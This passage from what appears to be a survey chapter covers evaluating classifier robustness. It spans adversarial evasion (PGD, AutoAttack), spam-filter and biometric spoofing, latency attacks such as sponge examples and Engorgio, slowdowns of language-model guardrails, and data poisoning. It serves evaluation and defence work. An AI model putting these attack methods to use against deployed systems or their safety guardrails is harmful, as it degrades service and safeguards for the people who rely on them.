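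*S*(*x*) = {*x*′ : |*x*′_j − *x*_j| ≤ *ε* and 0 ≤ *x*′_j ≤ 1 for every *j*}.

This is an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the largest single change. An ℓ₂ budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total change with an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ₂ budget could change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so a score under one can't be converted into a score under the other.

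Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier *f* gets right under every allowed change:

*RA*(*ε*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*ᵢ)].

Here *n* is the number of test inputs, *y*ᵢ is the true label of input *x*ᵢ, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so an image the classifier already gets wrong does not count as robust. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered inputs), and the difference between them is the degradation. For a malware detector, the evaluator averages over the malicious files only, and 1 minus robust accuracy is then the false negative rate under attack.

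Evaluators can't check every allowed image, so they run several attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. If one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of ten and another breaks images 2 and 3, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%, but together they give 70%. Adding another attack can lower the estimate but never raise it. If all the attacks search badly, the evaluator will report a high robust accuracy for a fragile classifier.

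Even well-studied models can score noticeably differently under different attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results from two adversarial evaluations of the same classifiers, both with a budget of 4/255. A ViT-B/16 scored 52.2% in one evaluation and 49.7% in the other. A larger model, ConvNeXt-L, scored 61.7% and 60.1%.

### Projected gradient descent

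The usual search uses the classifier's loss *L*, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the following update:

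*x*^(t+1) = Π_S( *x*^(t) + *α* × sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*, *x*^(t), *y*)) ).

- *x*^(t) is the altered image after *t* steps. The search often starts from a random point in *S*(*x*).
- ∇ₓ *L*(*f*, *x*^(t), *y*) is the gradient of the loss at that image, for classifier *f* and true label *y*.
- sign(…) keeps only the direction for each value, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero).
- *α* is the step size.
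- Π_S is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in *S*(*x*) if the step has left the set.

For an ℓ∞ budget, projection just clips each value to within the budget of its starting point. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 3. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 103, 106 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker uses it to increase the loss. The word "descent" comes from training, where engineers use gradient descent to reduce the loss.

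Against a linear classifier, one step the size of the whole budget finds the best attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes with the image, so the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The search can still stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss but an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere in the set. Evaluators therefore use more steps and several random starting points. They usually write the number of steps after the attack's name, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does with PGD-20 and PGD-100.

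Engineers use the same search to defend classifiers. In adversarial training, they attack the training images as training proceeds and teach the classifier the right labels for the altered versions. The result depends on how long they train. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained with 10-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first reduction in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then dropped as training continued. Two teams using the same recipe could therefore publish different scores because they stopped training at different times.

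### A fixed budget or the smallest successful change

PGD answers a question about one budget: can the attacker change the label while staying within *ε*? Other attacks look for the smallest change *δ* that works:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*.

The bars stand for the chosen measure of size, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ₂. If the evaluator knew this smallest distance for every test image, they could draw the whole security evaluation curve from a single run, because robust accuracy at budget *ε* is the share of images with a distance greater than *ε*. For example, if five images have distances of 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20 steps, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 8 steps and 40% at a budget of 10.

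In practice, the search may return a change that works but isn't the smallest possible. The distances are then too large and the curve is too high. An attack with a fixed budget can use all its effort at the budget that matters, and it doesn't stop just across the boundary. But the evaluator has to run it again for each point on the curve.

That extra work is worthwhile because robust accuracy can fall quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small network design on CIFAR-10 at four noise magnitudes. With PGD-based training, robust accuracy was 46.95%, 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48%.

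### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An evaluator who uses PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice produces a weak attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings.

The first is APGD-CE, a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

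The second uses the same search but replaces the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier gives the right label a probability extremely close to 1, cross-entropy and its gradient can round to zero, leaving the attacker with no direction to search in. Engineers can cause this by accident if they multiply all the classifier's class scores by 100, which changes none of its answers. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is unaffected by this scaling. For a correctly classified image, it divides the right class's lead over the runner-up by the top class's lead over the third. The attacker tries to push this ratio below zero. With class scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if the scores are 500, 300 and 100.

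Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), the third attack, searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. It approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface near the current image, moves the image to that surface, and repeats, keeping the image close to the original. An image counts as broken if FAB's change fits within the budget.

The last attack, Square, needs no gradient. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the change if they move closer to a misclassification. This gives the evaluator some protection against overestimating the robustness of a classifier whose gradients are useless to the other three attacks.

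In the standard version of AutoAttack, the second and third attacks target several wrong classes in turn. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the share of images that no attack breaks is the AutoAttack accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool for RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this field.

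RobustBench is a public leaderboard and collection of models. Each board fixes the data set and the budget so that scores are comparable, and RobustBench restricts the kinds of defence it accepts to exclude those that only make gradients useless. Its maintainers worry that people will design defences around AutoAttack, so they also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular model, especially where AutoAttack raises a warning that its estimate of robust accuracy may be too high. They treat the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for a model as the one that counts.

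Some evidence suggests that AutoAttack's figures don't depend on its particular set of four attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA, a separately developed attack that matches AutoAttack's performance in tests that include leading models from the leaderboard. This agreement is reassuring, though both attacks could miss the same alterations.

A score labelled "AutoAttack" may not come from the full procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three attacks on a fixed quarter of the test images because computing power was limited, and its scores were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, evaluators routinely measure clean and robust accuracy on different samples. *EasyRobust* (2025), for example, reports clean accuracy on 50,000 images and robust accuracy on 5,000.

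### The leading scores

The highest scores come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a step before each activation function in networks that had already gone through adversarial training. The step replaces a feature's value with its average over the training set if the two are close, and otherwise leaves the value alone. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, so removing them stops an attacker from using them while the network loses almost no clean accuracy. This raised the record for accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

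In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard and found these modified networks at the top of all four boards. The last two columns below follow from his figures. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Degradation (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 18.32 | 19.6% |
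| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.23 | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.35 | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.68 | 21.2% |

Even the best model for CIFAR-10 loses almost a fifth of its correct answers to changes of at most eight steps per colour value. The ImageNet model loses a slightly larger share to changes of at most four steps. All the robust accuracies are upper bounds. Amini and colleagues added their step only after training because it passes no gradient for features near the average. The step may also hide information from gradient-based attacks, so an attack designed to get around it would be a better test than a standard one.

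In July 2026, Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard. It is unclear whether progress has stopped or researchers have stopped submitting models. Papers from 2026 still report gains, but often on small networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports a gain of 4.99 points for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured against several attacks together. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a similar network, PreActResNet-18, where an established method from 2020 reaches 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such experiments can show that a method helps a particular network, but not that it would improve on the 75% robust accuracy that much larger networks already reach.

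### How much the attacker knows

PGD and three of AutoAttack's four parts need the classifier's gradients, so the leading scores assume a white-box attacker. Black-box attackers have only the classifier's outputs, and grey-box attackers have to rely on a substitute classifier. Attacks built on a substitute depend on transfer, the tendency of inputs that fool one classifier to fool another.

To measure the effect of the attacker's knowledge, an evaluator keeps the classifier, test inputs and budget fixed and changes only what the attacker can see. The five-word toy spam filter ("free" 2.0, "meeting" −1.8, "watch" 1.5, "thanks" −1.2, "buy" 0.6) is small enough to work through by hand. The spam message again starts at a score of 2.5 and must fall below 0.

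As before, a spammer who knows the weights needs two changes, and no test messages.

A spammer who doesn't know the filter's weights but can see its score sends the original message and then five versions, each with a different word changed. The difference between each version's score and the original's gives the weight of the changed word. After these six messages, the spammer knows as much as one who had the weights from the start.

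If the filter returns only "spam" or "legitimate", the same five single changes are all labeled "spam", and the spammer learns very little from them. The spammer then tries pairs of changes. Four of the ten pairs work, so the spammer needs at most seven more messages, or twelve in total. The first pair to work may be "free" and "buy", which only just gets the message through.

Finally, a spammer who can't test emails on the real filter trains a substitute filter on other emails. Suppose the substitute gives "watch" a weight of 1.9, "thanks" −1.6, "buy" 1.4, "free" 1.1 and "meeting" −0.9. The signs are all correct, but the weights are in the wrong order, so the spammer obfuscates "watch" and "buy" first. That leaves the real score at 0.4, and the spammer has to obfuscate "free" too to get through.

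| What the spammer has | Changes needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 2 | 0 |
| The filter's scores | 2 | 6 |
| The filter's verdicts | 2 | up to 12 |
| A substitute filter | 3 | 0 |

At a budget of two changes, the filter withstands only the spammer with the substitute, and at three it withstands none of the spammers. The evaluator should also report the number of test messages, which is a second budget. With 20,000 words, the spammer who sees scores needs 20,001 messages, which a mail provider might notice. The spammer who sees only verdicts would have about 200 million pairs of words to test, and so would need a more efficient search.

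Biggio and colleagues, in their chapter on support vector machines, compared an attacker who knows the trained classifier with a grey-box attacker, who trains a substitute and could label its training data by querying the real classifier. They report that the grey-box attacker can also reliably evade the target. Keeping the weights secret therefore gave little protection in their experiments on handwritten digits and malware in PDF files.

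For image classifiers, AutoAttack lets an evaluator compare an attacker who can only query the classifier with one who has full access, with little extra work. Square, one of its attacks, uses only the classifier's scores, so running it separately on the whole test set gives the robust accuracy against a query-only attacker. A transfer attack needs a separate run, and its result depends heavily on the substitute model. The evaluator should report the substitute's training data and model type, because a failed transfer may only mean that the substitute was a poor copy.

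### One impostor, one client

Some evaders, such as an impostor who wants to enter a building as a particular employee, care about only one case. The second experiment in Biggio and colleagues' 2014 paper measures such a targeted attack on a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint.

The user claims an identity and presents a face and a fingerprint. One program compares the face with the one stored for that person, another does the same for the fingerprint, and each gives a similarity score. The system then divides the likelihood of this pair of scores for a genuine user by its likelihood for an impostor, and accepts the user if the ratio is high enough. Many people believed such a system would be harder to fool than one that uses a single trait, because an impostor would have to fake both.

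The data came from a NIST collection of scores for 517 people. Each person supplied one genuine score and 516 impostor scores for each trait, which makes 266,772 impostor attempts. Biggio and colleagues used 80% of the samples to estimate the score distributions and 20% for testing. Their impostor can fake one trait and knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but not the rule for combining the scores or its threshold.

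They simulated the fakes rather than making fake fingers or masks, and assumed that each fake was perfect, meaning it gets the same score as the real trait. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they took an impostor's fingerprint and face scores and replaced only the fingerprint score with a genuine user's. To simulate a fake face, they replaced only the face score.

The system's threshold was set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors when there was no attack. A perfect fake face raised the false acceptance rate from 0.1% to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%. The system still accepted 90% of genuine users, because the attack didn't change their scores.

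The rule helps explain this result. The system treats the two traits as independent, so it multiplies the ratio for the face by the ratio for the fingerprint. If a fingerprint score is 10,000 times as likely for a genuine user, and the face score is 100 times as likely for an impostor, the product is still 100 to 1 in favour of accepting. Very strong evidence from one trait outweighs moderate evidence against the user from the other, which helps genuine users who have a bad photograph but also lets the impostor in.

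Biggio and colleagues warned that assuming a perfect fake may be too pessimistic. The 0.70 is also less precise than one would expect from the huge number of impostor attempts, because the test set contained only about a hundred genuine scores to copy from, a fifth of 517.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues later tested the assumption in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016), using fakes made from gelatin, silicone, printed photographs and other materials. The fakes' scores rarely matched those of genuine traits and usually fell between the impostors' and the genuine users'. In a new experiment, with a threshold that rejected 2% of genuine users, the same kind of likelihood-ratio rule accepted an average of 37.8% of impostors with fake fingerprints and 3.1% of those with fake faces. It accepted almost no impostors without fakes. The fingerprint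 results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points over 25 runs.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those of 2014, because the people, matching programs and threshold were all different, but the fingerprint was the weaker point in both cases. The tests with real fakes still favoured the attacker in one respect, because the fingerprints came from people who had cooperated in making the moulds.

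The 2016 paper also turned the quality of the fake into something like an attack budget. It models the fake's score as

*S*_F = *a* × *S*_G + (1 − *a*) × *S*_I,

where *S*_G is a score drawn from genuine users, *S*_I is one drawn from impostors, and *a* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *a* is always 1, the fake is perfect, and if it is always 0, the fake is worthless. By varying the distribution of *a*, an evaluator can see how false acceptances grow with the quality of the fakes, including fakes better than any made so far. For the likelihood-ratio rule, simulated high-quality fake faces got in 51.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the real ones in the test. The low figure for faces may therefore say more about the photographs and videos that the researchers used than about the system.

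A defence designed to expect perfect fakes can do worse against real ones. One rule in the 2016 comparison expected perfect fakes of either trait, and it accepted 49.8% of the impostors with actual fake fingerprints, more than the ordinary rule did. Results varied too much between runs to read much into the difference, but they showed no sign of a benefit.

### Whether robustness costs clean accuracy

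Training a classifier to resist evasion may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

Raising a classifier's robust accuracy sometimes requires lowering its clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier must choose between two classes. One feature points to the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it. Another 10,000 features each point to the right class only 52% of the time, independently of one another, and the attacker can flip up to 400 of them. Without an attack, a majority vote of the 10,000 weak features is right more than 99.99% of the time. But on average only 5,200 of them vote correctly and 4,800 incorrectly, so flipping 400 of the correct ones almost always reverses the result. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

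Bunzel reports that Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent and not merely a result of poor training. Their argument holds only if real classifiers depend on features that are informative but easy to change. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) provides evidence that they do. It studied face-recognition models designed to stop attackers from reconstructing the training photographs. The models that best resisted reconstruction relied most on these fragile features. They still recognised faces well, but small alterations fooled them more easily.

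In 2019 Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts: ordinary error, where the classifier already gets the input wrong, and boundary error, where it gets the input right but an allowed change reverses the answer. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust error of 24.72%, made up of 6.40% ordinary error and 18.32% boundary error. For ImageNet, robust error is 37.88%, and the larger part, 21.20%, is ordinary error. The split does not imply that reducing one part increases the other. On ImageNet in particular, a classifier with lower ordinary error could also be more robust, as long as its new correct answers were not all close to a decision boundary.

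Bunzel has made the best measurements so far of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. He compared each robust model's clean accuracy with that of ordinarily trained models. Against the best ordinary model for the same data, the average gap ranges from 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ budget to 29.5 points on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training accounts for only part of this gap, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and sometimes far more data. When he compared models with the same or a similar architecture, the gap shrank to between 3.5 and 17.5 points.

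His ImageNet figure, an average gap of 8.5 points, is probably the most trustworthy. All 30 robust models there have a published ordinary counterpart with the same architecture, and 29 of them used no extra training data. On the other boards, many comparisons rely on a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary model with the same one. Some of the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with older recipes, though, and newer recipes would raise their accuracy and widen the gap.

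These numbers show how much clean accuracy existing robust models have lost, not the least that any method must lose. The loss has shrunk on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.0%. At least some gains in robust accuracy barely change clean accuracy, such as the 2.56-point improvement on ImageNet from the step that Amini and colleagues added.

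Another reply, from Pang and colleagues in 2022, is that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled if researchers define robustness properly. The usual definition requires the same answer for every image in the allowed set, so even a perfect classifier fails if the set is large enough to include pictures of something else. This objection is strong for large budgets, but a change of 4/255, the budget at which the 8.5-point gap on ImageNet was measured, rarely turns a photograph of one thing into a photograph of another.

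Whether a method improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends partly on how improvement is measured. *Robust Alignment* scores methods by the average of the two accuracies, but the choice of average can change the ranking. On CIFAR-10, AWP reaches 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, while SOVR reaches 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR has the higher ordinary average, 65.65 against 65.60, but AWP has the higher harmonic mean, 61.93 against 61.63, because the harmonic mean penalises a low value more. Bunzel refuses to combine the two numbers for this reason. An engineer who expects few attacks will care more about clean accuracy and one who expects many will care more about robust accuracy, but a single average applies the same weighting for both.

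## Test-time attacks that cause false alarms or delay

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues judged test-time availability attacks uncommon. At the time, ordinary ways to deny service, such as flooding a server with traffic, seemed easier. Since then, engineers have built many models that need much more computation for some inputs than for others. Some networks stop early when an input looks easy, and language models keep producing text until they generate an end marker. An attacker can now slow such a system with a modest number of ordinary-sized inputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews dozens of these attacks. Risk assessors have started to ask about them too. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes a questionnaire for system owners, and its availability part has a question about extra resource use. Most of the evidence comes from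 laboratories, though, and doesn't show that real attackers prefer these methods to ordinary flooding.

### Inputs that set off false alarms

An attacker can make a filter reject legitimate material by running the evasion search in the opposite direction. In the five-word toy spam filter, a legitimate email that contains only "meeting" and "thanks" scores −1.8 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −3.4. Adding "free" and "watch" raises the score to 0.1, and the filter blocks the email. But spammers can rarely edit other people's mail. They would have to add the words indirectly, such as by posting them to a mailing list whose members quote earlier messages in their replies.

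Barreno and colleagues imagined a way around this problem for a system that blocks any computer it detects an intrusion from. The attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, which the system then blocks. The classifier makes no mistake, because the traffic really is an intrusion, so an evaluator has to count the legitimate connections that the system refuses afterwards.

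The survey by Gu and colleagues describes Semantic-DoS, an attack that feeds a robot's audio channel short phrases that sound like safety warnings. The attack made the robot stop to protect people in up to 98.3% of attempts.

The attacker can also leave legitimate inputs alone and waste reviewers' time by sending harmless inputs that look malicious. Suppose a company receives 6,000 legitimate emails an hour. Its filter holds 1% of them for review, along with 20 malicious ones, which makes 80 alarms an hour. Four reviewers can each check 30 an hour, or 120 in total. If an attacker sends 400 harmless emails an hour and the filter holds 360 of them, the reviewers receive 440 alarms an hour, far more than they can check.

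The reviewers can check 120 alarms an hour but now face 440, an increase from 20 to 110 alarms per reviewer-hour. If they choose at random, they reach only about 5 of the 20 malicious emails and 16 of the 60 legitimate ones, and the rest stay in quarantine. The false positive rate on ordinary users' mail is still 1%. If the evaluator counts the attacker's harmless emails as legitimate, the rate becomes 420 out of 6,400, or 6.6%, but that figure depends on how many emails the attacker sends. It is clearer to report separately the false positive rate for ordinary users, the share of the attacker's emails that cause an alarm, and the alarms per reviewer-hour, all at the threshold the company uses.

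### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) present the best-known attack on processing time. They designed inputs, called sponge examples, to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. They kept the input length fixed, so any increase in time or energy came from the text's content, not its length.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and unusual strings split into more of them. The 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, or 7 with one typing error, while the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters, becomes 16. A translation model also runs once for every token it produces, so an input that causes a long output takes much more computation. Many of the values inside a neural network are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping them, so an input that produces fewer zeros makes those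 chips use more energy.

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples with a genetic algorithm. They started with a pool of random texts, estimated how much computation each required, and kept the tenth that required the most. They then joined the left part of one text to the right part of another, made some random changes, and repeated the process. They estimated the computation from the number of operations when they had access to the model, and from the measured response time or energy use when they did not.

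The table gives some of their results for the version with access, relative to natural text of the same length.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.86× | 2.06× | 1.27× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.50× | 26.64× | 20.56× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 2.72× | 4.32× | 3.89× |
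| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.36× | 30.81× | 26.49× |

Random text is a useful control. In the grammar task, it uses almost as much energy as a sponge example, so the search adds little. In the German translation task, nearly all of the increase comes from the search. On image classifiers, sponge examples raised energy use by only 1–3% on a simulated chip, a difference too small to observe reliably on real graphics processors. Most of these classifiers resize every picture to the same dimensions and then perform much the same calculation on each, which leaves the attacker little to exploit.

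The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing nothing about its internals. With 50-character inputs, the response time rose from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds in the worst of several runs. That result comes from the service as it was then, and is weak evidence about today's translators.

### Why accuracy does not register a delay

Accuracy doesn't measure response time, so an attack that delays every answer but changes none leaves accuracy unchanged. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) points out that an attack on an object detector can likewise increase delay and energy use without reducing nominal accuracy.

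*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an attack that raises energy use while changing few predictions. It targets spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses and use less energy when there are fewer of them. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, altering each input individually raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 and preserved at least 98% of the predictions, so accuracy can't have changed by more than two percentage points.

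Other latency attacks do lower accuracy, but the drop doesn't measure how long users had to wait. Counting every answer that misses a deadline as an error would make accuracy reflect delay, but the result would depend on the deadline and wouldn't distinguish late answers from wrong ones.

### Detectors, early exits and language models

Later attacks add work at some step inside the system. For example, an object detector proposes many boxes that might contain objects, then compares overlapping boxes and deletes duplicates. This second step, called non-maximum suppression, can take time that grows with the square of the number of boxes. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that an attack called Groundswell raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, or 188-fold. Total processing time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because the detector also does other work.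 An evaluator should therefore time the whole system.

An independent test by Monteuuis and colleagues, which the survey also covers, casts doubt on how practical such attacks are. The four attacks they tested did not transfer between versions of the YOLO detector. They also calculated that when the box comparison runs on a graphics processor, an attacker can't produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

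Newer detectors omit this step, but *TrackFlood* (2026) found that the delay then occurs in the tracker, the program that follows objects from one video frame to the next. Tracking time rose by a factor of up to 2.2 in crowded scenes. The whole system can slow down much less. When the same alteration, of at most 8/255, was applied to every frame, total processing time with one common tracker rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline.

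Early-exit networks can answer at several points and stop at the first one where they are confident enough. DeepSloth, another attack in the survey, keeps confidence low so that the network continues. In one test, where the later layers ran on a remote server, the attack raised average latency from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The slowdowns were about 22-fold and 1.5-fold, but such ratios are hard to interpret without the times themselves.

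For language models, the ratio depends partly on the maximum output length. The Engorgio attack suppresses the end marker and typically pushes the output past 90% of this limit. If ordinary answers have 200 tokens and the limit is 2,000, the attacker can lengthen them at most tenfold, and doubling the limit doubles that factor. This also matters for classification, because some companies use language models as guardrails, which check the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. One attack in the survey increased guardrails' latency up to 148-fold by making them reason at length.

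### What expensive inputs do to a queue

A small share of expensive inputs can use up most of a service's capacity. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 ordinary inputs a second, each costing one unit of work. An attacker replaces 5% of the traffic with inputs that cost 30 units. The mean cost becomes

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 units,

so capacity falls to 1,000 / 2.45, or about 408 inputs a second. Only about 388 of those come from ordinary users. The classifier still labels everything as accurately as before, but the attacker's 5% of inputs now takes up 61% of the work.

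If 1,000 inputs arrive every second, the queue grows by 592 a second. After one minute it holds about 35,500 inputs, and a new input waits 87 seconds. Limiting the number of requests would not necessarily help, because that number has not changed. Shumailov and colleagues make this point about sponge examples in general.

Waiting times can rise sharply even if the service keeps up. For a single server with random arrivals, the average wait before processing is

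*W* = *λ* × E[*S*²] / (2 × (1 − *ρ*)),

where *λ* is the arrival rate, *S* is the processing time of an input, E[*S*²] is the average of its square, and *ρ* is the share of time the server is busy. At 400 ordinary inputs a second, each taking 1 millisecond, the server is busy 40% of the time and the average wait is a third of a millisecond. If 5% of the inputs take 30 milliseconds instead, the server is busy 98% of the time and the average wait is about 460 milliseconds. Squaring the processing time gives the slow inputs a large weight, because everyone behind them has to wait.

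Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring, before deployment, how much computation natural inputs need, and then stopping any input that exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 units, the mean in the example would be 1.10 units per input and capacity would recover to about 909 inputs a second. But the service would also stop any legitimate input that needs more than 3 units, so the evaluator should report how many legitimate inputs exceed the cut-off.

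### A measured example with a shared queue

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied how an attack on an image-classification system with two models affects other users. A small model on the user's device takes 1.30 milliseconds. If the gap between its two highest class probabilities is too small, the device sends the image to a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds on average. The attacker shrinks this gap using projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. This raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

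The number of requests reaching the cloud each second is

*Λ* × [(1 − *φ*) × *q*_b + *φ* × *q*_a].

Here *Λ* is the total number of requests a second, *φ* is the attacker's share of them, and *q*_b and *q*_a are the shares of ordinary and attacked images that go to the cloud. With 50 requests a second and no attack, about 23 reach the cloud, which can process about 36.5. If half of all requests come from the attacker and all of those go to the cloud, the load is 50 × (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 1) = 36.5, and no capacity is left. The attacker needs a much larger share of the traffic here than the 5% in the queue example, because replacing two ordinary images with attacked ones adds only about one cloud request.

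Near that limit, the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users rose 10.46-fold. That ratio is specific to this setup. The survey reports that it ranged from 2.26 to 12.8 across four arrival patterns, while the latency under attack stayed between 1.6 and 1.7 seconds. The system holds at most 64 requests and rejects any others that arrive while it is full. At 27.4 milliseconds each, 64 requests take 1.75 seconds, so the queue size probably limits the latency. Since the latency figure covers only admitted requests, it has to be reported with the rejection rate.

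### Latency, energy and throughput

If 5% of inputs take 30 times as long and none have to queue, the median latency stays the same and the 99th percentile rises 30-fold. If only 0.5% are slow, neither changes, although the total work still rises by 14.5%. An evaluator should therefore also measure throughput for legitimate users, meaning how many of their inputs the service completes each second during the attack. For a device with a battery, energy per input may matter more than any of these, because the attack can drain the battery without causing a noticeable delay.

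Timing is noisy, so clean and attacked inputs should run on the same machine under the same load. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy use and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. Gu and colleagues warn in the survey against treating repeated timings of one input as separate attacks, because the repeats show only how much the machine's timing varies.

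The report should also include the resources the attacker needs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that searching for sponge examples without access to the model can take prohibitively long, partly because the target responds more slowly as the search finds better examples. A slow search may be acceptable if the attacker can reuse one input thousands of times, but not if every video frame needs a new alteration.

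### One blocked user or a failing service

An attack that blocks one user barely changes an average over all users, just as an attack on one email barely changes overall accuracy. The evaluator should therefore separately measure the rejection rate and waiting time for each chosen user.

To show that a service fails for everyone, the evaluator has to measure other people's requests during the attack. In the Azure experiment, the researchers sent one sample at a time and timed only their own requests, so the six-second delay does not show that any other customer had to wait.

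Defences can also shift the harm from one group of users to another. To defend the two-model system, Gu and colleagues tested limiting each user's cloud requests and giving priority to logged-in users. This protected logged-in users, but an attacker with many identities could still overload the service for the rest. According to the survey, a further limit on all requests from users who had not logged in cut the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then rejected 52.1% of legitimate cloud requests from users without a login, up from 2.8%. Those users got the small model's answer instead, and estimated accuracy across all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

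## Training-data attacks that block legitimate inputs or lower accuracy overall

If a spam filter retrains on incoming mail, an attacker can teach it to block legitimate emails by padding spam with ordinary words. To measure the damage, an evaluator trains the filter on the attacker's emails and then tests it on clean ones.

### Retraining with a fixed share of poison

The evaluator measures the degradation like this:

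1. Train the classifier on clean data and record its performance on a clean test set.
2. Fix the attacker's share of the training data and generate that much poison, without using the test set.
3. Add the poison to the clean training data and train a new classifier from scratch, with the same settings as before.
4. Measure the new classifier on the same test set and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for larger shares to get a security evaluation curve.

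Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, recommend identical training settings because a network trained for fewer steps is likely to underfit, and the evaluator would then blame the poison for errors caused by short training. They also reserved 30% of the training images as a validation set so that the simulated attacker could estimate the damage without seeing the test images.

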